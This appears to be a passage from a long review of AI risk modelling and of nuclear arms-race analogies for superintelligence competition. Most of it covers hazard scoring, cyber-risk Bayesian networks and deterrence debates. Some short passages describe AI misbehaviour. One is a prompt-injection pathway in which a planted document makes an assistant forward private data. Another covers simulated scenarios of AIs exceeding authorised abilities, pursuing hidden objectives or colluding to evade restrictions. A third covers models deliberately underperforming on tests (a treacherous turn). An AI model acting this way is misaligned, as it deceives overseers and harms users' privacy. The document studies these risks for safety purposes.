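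The study's analysts examined two American reactors in detail and put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 400 similar reactors would have one meltdown every 50 years on average, so the accident record would eventually show whether the estimate was badly wrong. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty but that its method was sound. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island a year later involved a small coolant leak and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important sources of risk.

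All this depended on stable designs. The failure rate of an old valve was a good guide to that of a similar new one, and reactors did not change their own designs while engineers studied them. Aviation also relies on the failure rates of parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for 114,155 years to reach a billion hours, so a manufacturer can't show compliance by test flights alone.

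*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. For example, a rule might require a reactor building to withstand a particular pipe break, however unlikely the break is. AI developers can't yet give strong guarantees of this kind, because they fit a model's billions of internal numbers to data instead of designing its parts. The paper therefore calls for more research on provably safe AI.

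### Why AI is a harder case

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a power grid. An engineer can map the grid's generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system can also fail in ways its designers never considered, for example by meeting its stated objective in a way they did not intend. Wisakanto and colleagues liken assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error.

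In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other dangerous industries that companies trying to build human-level AI could use. The techniques included checklists, risk matrices and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. They thought the ten techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, but that learning from other industries was an obvious step companies should not skip. Two frameworks published in 2025 are attempts to adapt the techniques to AI.

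### Scoring hazards in broad bands

The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues starts with a list of hazards in four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and what it could harm. Each category divides into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. For every item, assessors imagine that this property alone rose to the highest level plausible for the system, and work out what harm would become possible. For instance, a model with modest skills might become dangerous if it had unrestricted internet access.

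Assessors look for harm that a system could cause through competence as well as incompetence. A system that plans very well but misunderstands the side effects of its plans combines the two, and tests designed only to find errors may miss the danger. Assessors can also examine pairs of properties that are harmless separately but may be harmful together.

Assessors then trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm. In one of the framework's examples, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its store of reference material. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. When a user later asks a routine question, the assistant retrieves the instructions and forwards private data to the attacker. Assessors can trace this pathway forwards from the system's abilities, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. Working backwards helps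 them find routes they would miss by starting with the technology.

Finally, assessors score each scenario for severity and likelihood. Severity runs from 1, for marginal harm, to 6, for a global catastrophe. Likelihood runs from 0, for odds below one in a trillion, to 8, for odds between 1:1 and 1:10. A fixed table converts the two scores into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Test results can support any of these estimates. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that would be partial evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

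Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands to avoid false precision, but the top band, level 8, is too broad to distinguish the positions in some disputes about a singularity. Someone who gave a catastrophe a 15% chance and someone who gave it a 45% chance would both choose level 8.

The headline result is the highest risk level of any scenario, so that many small risks can't hide a large one in an average. Because it does not add risks up, one scenario at level 7 gives the same headline result as fifty, and readers have to consult a separate table to see the difference. Within a team, assessors estimate independently, discuss large differences, and then adopt the highest remaining estimate. A larger team will therefore tend to report more risk than a smaller one, even if its members are no more worried on average.

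Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors will disagree and that nobody can properly validate scores for events that have never happened. They chose to cover many hazards roughly instead of a few precisely, and describe this as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". A related framework, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as intent and reach. It then also traces pathways to harm, but does not put numbers on them.

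### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray and colleagues wanted results in ordinary units, such as dollars per year. They developed their method on cyberattacks, where AI already increases the danger and companies keep records of losses. Their basic formula is:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $15 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 4%, the expected damage would rise to $40 million. A test of hacking skill alone would not measure the effect of the extra attempts, which accounts for most of the increase.

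The method has six steps. Analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Murray and colleagues generated 560 combinations and kept a few that seemed plausible and representative. Next, analysts divide each attack into stages that an expert can estimate. They then use past incidents to work out the baseline risk without AI.

In the fourth step, analysts choose indicators, usually benchmarks whose tasks resemble the stages of the attack, and rank the tasks by difficulty. In the fifth step, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve one of these tasks but nothing harder, and estimate how likely attackers would be to complete each stage with its help. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. For every estimate, they give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then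 discuss and revise their answers, but don't have to agree.

In the last step, a Bayesian network combines the estimates. A computer draws a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The resulting spread of possible totals can support a claim such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion once a model reaches a given score.

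A regulator could compare that claim with a risk tolerance, a limit on acceptable harm set in advance. Since each scenario covers only part of the danger, the regulator would first have to convert its overall limit into one for that scenario. If the scenario represented a tenth of all cyber risk, an overall limit of $1 billion would become $100 million. The true share is hard to know, and Murray and colleagues do not give a figure for total risk.

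### A ransomware attack with three false estimates

Murray and colleagues tested part of this process on a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment. The attackers were in the middle of a five-level capability scale, from amateurs to the most capable states, and the victim was a small or medium-sized business. An expert reviewed 12 probabilities for the attack without AI. The analysts had falsified three of these probabilities and the reasons given for them, and had warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values.

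| Stage | Original estimate and range | False estimate and range | Expert's response to the false estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hostile code on the victim's machines | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | A little high, perhaps 60% (40–80%) |
| Gain administrator-level control | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | A little high |
| Collect confidential files | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Not a significant obstacle |

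The expert objected to all three in the right direction. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. One expert and three estimates are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since a reviewer who has been warned is likely to look for mistakes. The result would also be less impressive if he disputed many of the nine genuine estimates.

The example does show an advantage of writing out the stages. Multiplying the three original best guesses gives 32%, and multiplying the false ones gives 19%. Two of the errors raise the product and the third lowers it, so they partly cancel. A reviewer who saw the stages could object to each error, but might not have noticed anything wrong from the product alone.

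Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the full method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The best AI of the time increased the modelled total risk in seven of them. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the attacks, and language models simulating experts made them on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about AI's effect as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts' estimates of total risk were lower than the human experts', and the gap grew with task difficulty. Both trends suggest that the method is least reliable for the most capable systems. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

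### From cyberattacks to loss of control

Murray, Barrett and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control of AI as well, although this risk has no baseline rate without AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that every stage of such modelling fails for this risk. Security experts have a standard list of the tactics attackers use, but there is no established way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps. No catastrophic cases have occurred so far. Tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, as opposed to its ability, are also too immature to supply reliable figures. Jakub Kryś, one of the four authors, also worked on the cyberattack models, so the paper's criticism does not reflect a general rejection of quantification.

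Carlucci and colleagues also decided against fault trees and event trees, because these trace disasters to the failure of particular parts. People could lose control of an AI gradually while every part worked as intended. For example, a company's reviewers might approve thousands of small changes by an AI, each acceptable alone, that together left the company unable to undo what the AI had built.

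Researchers applied three methods from systems safety to an imaginary AI company that lets AI agents write its code and has safeguards that real companies have described in public. The first method is used to find gaps in a planned system of control, the second to work out how a controller's action could be unsafe or come too late, and the third to examine how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to create danger.

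Using the first method, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Public documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail. They named someone who could expand the AI's use before an audit, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict it. The researchers stress that companies may have such people without saying so. They also acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn the system differently and found different hazards. Their methods do not produce a probability, but a company could give someone the authority to pause or restrict the AI without one.

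The evidence for human extinction is thinner still. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment). Researchers can already study how AI systems use tools and carry out long tasks, and how failures spread through connected networks. Whether these mechanisms could lead to an existential outcome is the most uncertain part, because evidence for the early steps of a scenario does not establish the later ones.

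Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of an existential outcome, P(E), as follows:

P(E) = p(1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, p is its probability, and Q is the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome if C happens. The last term covers permanent outcomes that occur without C, such as a gradual loss of human influence. No values are given because nobody has measured these quantities.

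The formula helps to show that a policy can reduce existential risk while also lowering Q, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, so judging a policy by Q alone can be a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from which people would recover nine times in ten, and a 2% chance of another from which they would recover half the time. Suppose also that the two can't both happen and that the formula's last term is zero. Each catastrophe then adds 1% to the existential risk, for a total of 2%, and Q is about 83%. A policy that entirely prevented the first kind would halve the existential risk to 1%, but Q would fall to 50% because only the catastrophe with the lower chance of recovery would remain.

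### How the methods cope with rapid acceleration

An intelligence explosion would weaken the evidence these methods use just when people most needed to know the risk. The lack of a failure record is already a problem, because a few years without a catastrophe show little about how likely one is. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 63% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. By the usual 95% standard, three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual chances above 63%. Even this weak conclusion assumes that the chance stays the same every year, which is unlikely if AI progress speeds up sharply.

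*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 paper on Bayesian networks, argues that these networks do not need a history of catastrophes because researchers can model the conditions that would lead to one. That is true, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities, and those estimates are hard to check without any past failures.

Simulations could provide part of the missing record. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes contained scenarios in which an AI might extend its own abilities beyond what people authorised, undermine rival AIs, pursue a hidden objective, or work with other AIs to get around restrictions. The scenarios are meant to test whether a score for loss-of-control risk predicts these failures. If it does, that would be useful evidence about which systems are more dangerous, but it would not show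 how often they would fail outside the simulation, where the stakes and opportunities differ.

Unknown scenarios are harder to simulate. Wisakanto and colleagues use a hazard list that makes assessors look beyond familiar dangers, but they say it can't fully deal with dangers nobody has imagined. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for causes missing from the model, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes to a disaster had a 0.1% chance of causing it and the missing ones 1%, such a model would leave out about nine-tenths of the risk.

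Murray and colleagues also admit that they favoured attacks resembling past ones. They argue that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total over the only 12 months they considered. In an intelligence explosion, 12 months could bring many years' worth of AI progress, so this argument would no longer work.

Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 17% in 30 days. If progress were ten times as fast, that length would grow almost fivefold in the same period, and the risk model would be out of date by the time the experts finished it.

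The indicators partly solve this problem. Once experts have linked benchmark tasks to risk, analysts can assess a new model from its scores without new expert estimates. But the scores stop tracking increases in risk once models can do the benchmark's hardest tasks, and faster progress would bring that point sooner. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest starting a new assessment when a warning sign appears, such as a sudden jump in a model's ability to deceive. This would help if the jump came early enough to leave time for the assessment.

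Recursive self-improvement is also hard to model in a Bayesian network because it is a loop, and the network's arrows can't form one. Analysts can represent the loop by copying the network for each month or each generation of AI, with arrows from one copy to the next. They would then need estimates for every copy, including the later ones, about which experts know least. The networks for cyberattacks cover a single year and don't use such copies.

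Safeguards may also fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that several checks can share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. If one shared flaw has a 5% chance of disabling every check, adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the risk of them all failing below 5%. An AI company is especially exposed to such failures when it uses copies of one model to write code, review it and monitor the results.

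Analysts can include a shared flaw as a common cause in a Bayesian network, provided they know about it. Murray and colleagues identify one that could matter more than any figure in their models. All their estimates depend on tests of what an AI can do. If testers fail to bring out the AI's full abilities, or it deliberately does badly, every risk estimate will be too low. Bostrom's treacherous turn would have this effect, making a dangerous system look safe in every scenario.

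### What an uncertain model is still good for

In 2020, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods used to quantify existential hazards. They compared the methods' rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use them, and how useful they were for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but they did find that people in the field often cited figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

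This suggests judging an estimate more by its evidence than by its method. A fault tree based on years of valve-failure data deserves more trust than a Bayesian network based on guesses, although the network can represent shared causes better. The ransomware estimates fall between these two because experts can compare their answers with real attacks. Estimates of a sudden loss of control have less evidence behind them than the valve or ransomware estimates, whichever method the analyst uses.

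Jackson and colleagues, who include contributors to both 2025 frameworks, found no consensus on how best to model AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods. Their workshop left open how to structure the models, how many scenarios to cover and in how much detail, how to combine test results with expert opinion, and how to check and update the answers. It also did not settle who should build the models, who should check them, or how much companies should disclose. More data might settle some of these questions, but others are disagreements about concepts or about who should have authority.

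Supporters of quantification argue that even doubtful numbers are easier to correct than words. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some attack tenfold and the damage does not change, its makers have to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. One of Murray and colleagues' models already makes a testable prediction that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice once AI can solve every task in a particular hacking benchmark.

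Researchers cannot wait to see whether extinction happens, but they can test some of the steps involved. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they stop it once they have detected it. If staff detect 80% of staged incidents in time and stop 90% of those, they prevent 72% overall. Better detection could then prevent up to 18 percentage points more, while better intervention could add at most 8. A company could use this comparison to decide where to spend its money without estimating the probability of extinction.

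People may treat a rough risk estimate as permission to proceed. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and readers cannot see those assumptions in the final figure. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions for each scenario, and warn that bad incentives could seriously distort the results. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. This would prevent a company from choosing the standard after seeing the results, though it could still argue that its system was safe enough.

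## Comparisons with the nuclear arms race

Safety engineering can help a company judge whether a system is safe enough to run, but it can't show whether a government would wait for that judgement if it believed a rival was about to pull ahead. No government has yet faced an intelligence explosion, but several have raced to build nuclear weapons, which might have let one of them dominate the rest, and historians know a good deal about what they did. Researchers compare AI with nuclear weapons because they hope this record can help them judge how states would behave.

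By 2009, some writers had called for rules to slow AI down. Like Vinge, supporters of the singularity hypothesis expected competition between countries to defeat such rules, and they sometimes cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading as an argument against regulation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how the two cases differ.

Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong focused on three differences. In an intelligence explosion, a small lead could turn into a huge military advantage, the research itself could cause a catastrophe, and treaties would be harder to verify and enforce. They concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree.

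### How a short lead could become decisive

Shulman and Armstrong worried mainly about how quickly a state could develop everything besides AI weapons once it had started an intelligence explosion. AI weapons themselves worried them less because a country with slightly worse drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

Suppose one country is three months behind another in AI development (the figures here are invented). When each country reaches a certain level of AI, its research runs at ten times the usual pace for six months, then returns to normal. By the time the second country reaches that level, the leader is ahead by 30 months of progress at the usual pace. The gap stays at 30 months until the leader's research slows, then shrinks to three months by the ninth month. The leader would have to use its advantage within those nine months. If its progress kept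 speeding up instead, the gap would keep growing.

Shulman and Armstrong cited the dates of the first nuclear tests as evidence that a government might get such a lead. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gaps range from three to eight years, but they don't measure how long each country would have needed alone, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and Britain had formally taken part. The later gaps also depend on when France and China decided to build a bomb, which the test dates don't show. The Soviet case is the most informative because it shows that a rival can remain years behind even after stealing important information.

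AI rivals seem to be much closer together than the nuclear rivals were. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, says the United States and China are probably only months apart and questions whether either could gain a decisive advantage.

History also gives little guidance on whether a state would use its lead. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Shulman and Armstrong argue that an intelligence explosion could let a state keep such a monopoly with much less money and far fewer deaths. A government that would not fight a major war to stay ahead might still stop its rivals if it could do so with little spending and few deaths.

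### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because someone might use them. Shulman and Armstrong thought that developing advanced AI would itself be dangerous, because a system might make the treacherous turn that Bostrom described. Every country would share that risk, but the winner of the race would take most of the benefit. Competition would also encourage developers to give AI more computing power, which might let it run too fast, or in too many copies, for people to supervise in detail.

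The Manhattan Project offers a partial precedent. Before the first test, its scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and kill everyone on Earth. The explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat the next layer of air and continue the reaction. As in the growth equations, the outcome depends on whether each step produces enough to drive the next. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it, mainly as radiation.

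Informal calculations at the time suggested that a nuclear bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller formally analyzed the risk in 1946. They deliberately exaggerated the danger where the physics was uncertain, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. They concluded in their abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". However, the margin narrowed at very high temperatures, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a firm experimental basis.

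Scientists in a wartime race did check before the test whether their work could end the world. But because the answer was reassuring, nobody had to choose between the bomb and human survival. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance, but this is better evidence of his beliefs than of what he or his government would have done. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought that the episode reveals little about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. They also noted that the formal analysis came after the tests, too late to protect anyone. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the scientists were extrapolating further from known facts.

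AI developers are in a worse position than the Manhattan Project's scientists, who could assess the risk of igniting the atmosphere by comparing two rates, both estimated from physics they mostly understood. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for the chance that a self-improving AI escapes control, so rivals could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless rivals to take the lead.

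### Why treaties could be worth more but harder to reach

When another country gets nuclear weapons, the added danger to everyone else is limited, because deterrence has been fairly stable and nuclear powers protect their allies. An AI able to start an intelligence explosion could threaten every state at once, either by accident or by making its owner dominant. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought that states had much stronger reasons to agree on controls for such AI than for nuclear weapons.

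A country that restricted AI would give up large economic and medical benefits. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so Shulman and Armstrong expected inspections to be extremely intrusive. Countries can impose sanctions on a state that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a secret intelligence explosion might make the violator of an AI treaty too strong for sanctions to matter.

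Verification looks less hopeless now than it did in 2011. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker argues that the difficulties might be no worse than those inspectors have overcome with nuclear weapons, if AI inspections focus on things that can be checked, such as chips, and preparations start early.

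Chips are harder to detect than uranium, and a thief can copy a finished AI model, which has no direct nuclear parallel. It may also be impossible to separate the uses of AI that a treaty allows from those it forbids. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". They argue that its civilian and military uses are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware.

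### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists. She excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations. These criteria suit a review of lessons, but they probably exclude many works arguing that there are no lessons to draw, so the number of works is poor evidence that the analogy is sound.

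Hatz found three uses of the comparison that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals interact. It makes radical proposals easier to take seriously, since governments in the 1940s discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. It also provides warnings about what might fail.

Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project and concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, important ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Developers who planned to leave their safety work until the last moment, counting on a comfortable lead, might have no time for it. If Ord is right, leaks would also make it harder for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

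Another comparison is with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They thought the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. This complicates Shulman and Armstrong's claim that states have more to gain from a treaty on AI. That may be true of states in general, but a country that expects to win the race may prefer no treaty.

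Risk analysts want to use the comparison to predict what states will do, but a forecast based on the Cold War superpowers' behaviour will be wrong if AI rivals behave quite differently. A Cold War concept can still help to describe such rivals. There has also been only one nuclear arms race, so analysts cannot observe how it would have gone under different leaders. They can get more cases by looking beyond nuclear weapons. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, notes that states have agreed to limit some weapons and tactics even during total war, and asks why arms control succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

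### The objection that AI is not an arms race

Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while an arms race is about weapons. The private sector also does most of the development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. The same scholars accept that an arms race in military AI is possible, and several prefer the term "technology race" for the wider competition. One of the works Hatz reviewed compares it to the space race, which the superpowers ran partly for prestige.

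The objection does little to weaken Shulman and Armstrong's argument, which never depended on AI being a weapon. Companies competing for customers can also neglect safety, and Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection, says that this is already happening. But the objection does affect what analysts should expect rivals to want, because two countries can both benefit from the same medical discovery. They may therefore have more reason to hold back than two countries competing over missiles. Game theory addresses whether they would trust each other enough to do so.

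Calling AI competition a race also implies a finishing line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as partly a marathon, in which countries try to accumulate gains from AI, net of losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that managed its risks well could then beat one that had developed the best systems first. The marathon comparison would be of little use if a single accident could kill everyone, or if an early lead were decisive.

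### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn the nuclear comparison into a strategy. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither superpower launches a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states would threaten this anyway, and that warnings, inspections and agreed steps of escalation could make the threats less likely to start a war.

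Despite its name, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas MAD relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reject criticisms based on MAD's requirements, such as the need to know who carried out an attack, because sabotage can set a project back even if nobody identifies the saboteur. This is a fair reply, but it means that the decades without a nuclear war are not much evidence that MAIM would work.

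Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its AI project whether it gave in or was sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push the state towards safer ones. They also think few states would persist once they understood how far their rivals would go.

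Rivals must also notice the danger in time. Fully automated AI research is the clearest trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, but consider this a problem with any race to superintelligence.

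Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three premises, using China and the United States as the example, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
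3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he defines the second premise to include a delay of that length, so the chance of such a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China's attacks cause such a delay and the United States refuses to back down. That risk matters as much as the 25% to someone deciding whether to support MAIM.

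Delaney's first premise is about what China expects, which may differ from what would happen. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not matter, because leaders who wrongly believed a disarming strike was coming could still attack first.

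The Cold War can also support nearly opposite advice. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the same period to recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive war. Nuclear deterrence required cities to be vulnerable to a rival's attack and weapons to survive it, and history alone is not enough to determine which of the two an AI data centre more closely resembles.

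### The triple risk, and who says there is a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States could lose a race to build superintelligence, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races also risked defeat and war, but nuclear weapons could not pursue their own goals, as a superintelligence might.

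Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely a preventive war would be. States have sometimes attacked rivals they feared would become too powerful. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Their leaders might think differently if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Disbelief in superintelligence makes war less likely, but it could also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

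It is also unclear whether a faster race would make war more likely. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage considers speed a danger because it encourages developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument applies only if the race stays open, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy.

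Their most disputed claim, quoted from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

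As evidence that China isn't racing to build superintelligence, Rendall and colleagues cite the absence of public statements or actions that suggest such a race, and the absence of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. This is reasonable evidence about China's public position but weaker evidence about its plans, because a government with a secret project would try to look the same. Whether the claim of a race is true also doesn't depend on who promotes it. But the claim could become true, as Rendall and colleagues warn, if American talk of a race convinced China that it had to join one.

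Others argue that racing would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use its lead that way. They recommend sharing safety research even with rivals, because no country benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War by telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, another study in Hatz's review found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required much more trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Sharing safety methods that reveal how an AI model works might be difficult for the same reason.

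### Testing the analogy feature by feature

An analogy supports a prediction only if the two cases share the features that produced the outcome, and those features differ from one prediction to the next. For example, the fact that uranium is radioactive and computer chips are not matters a great deal when predicting whether inspectors could verify an agreement, but not when predicting how much a country gains from being ahead. An analyst can therefore assess each prediction separately by listing the features it depends on and looking for evidence on whether both cases share them.

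| Conclusion | What it depends on | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A short lead is decisive | Progress stays fast long enough for the leader to use its advantage, and rivals can't copy the leader | Measure how quickly rivals match new models, and how often they steal them |
| Leaders will risk disaster to win | They think losing would be worse | See whether they delay valuable systems after serious warnings |
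| A treaty is hard to verify | Forbidden work looks like permitted work | Hold trial inspections with planted violations |
| Threats of sabotage deter a race | Rivals can detect and damage a project in time, and its owner gains by stopping | Compare the time needed for detection and sabotage with the expected speed of takeoff |

A War on the Rocks article on verifying AI agreements takes a similar approach, covering what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a violation soon enough. It calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that the questions come from nuclear history but have to be answered using facts about AI.

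The same finding may support one conclusion and weaken another. For example, if spies regularly stole the best AI models, a short lead would be less likely to be decisive, but a treaty would be harder to enforce because many more groups could have a copy.

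## Game-theory models of a race to superintelligence

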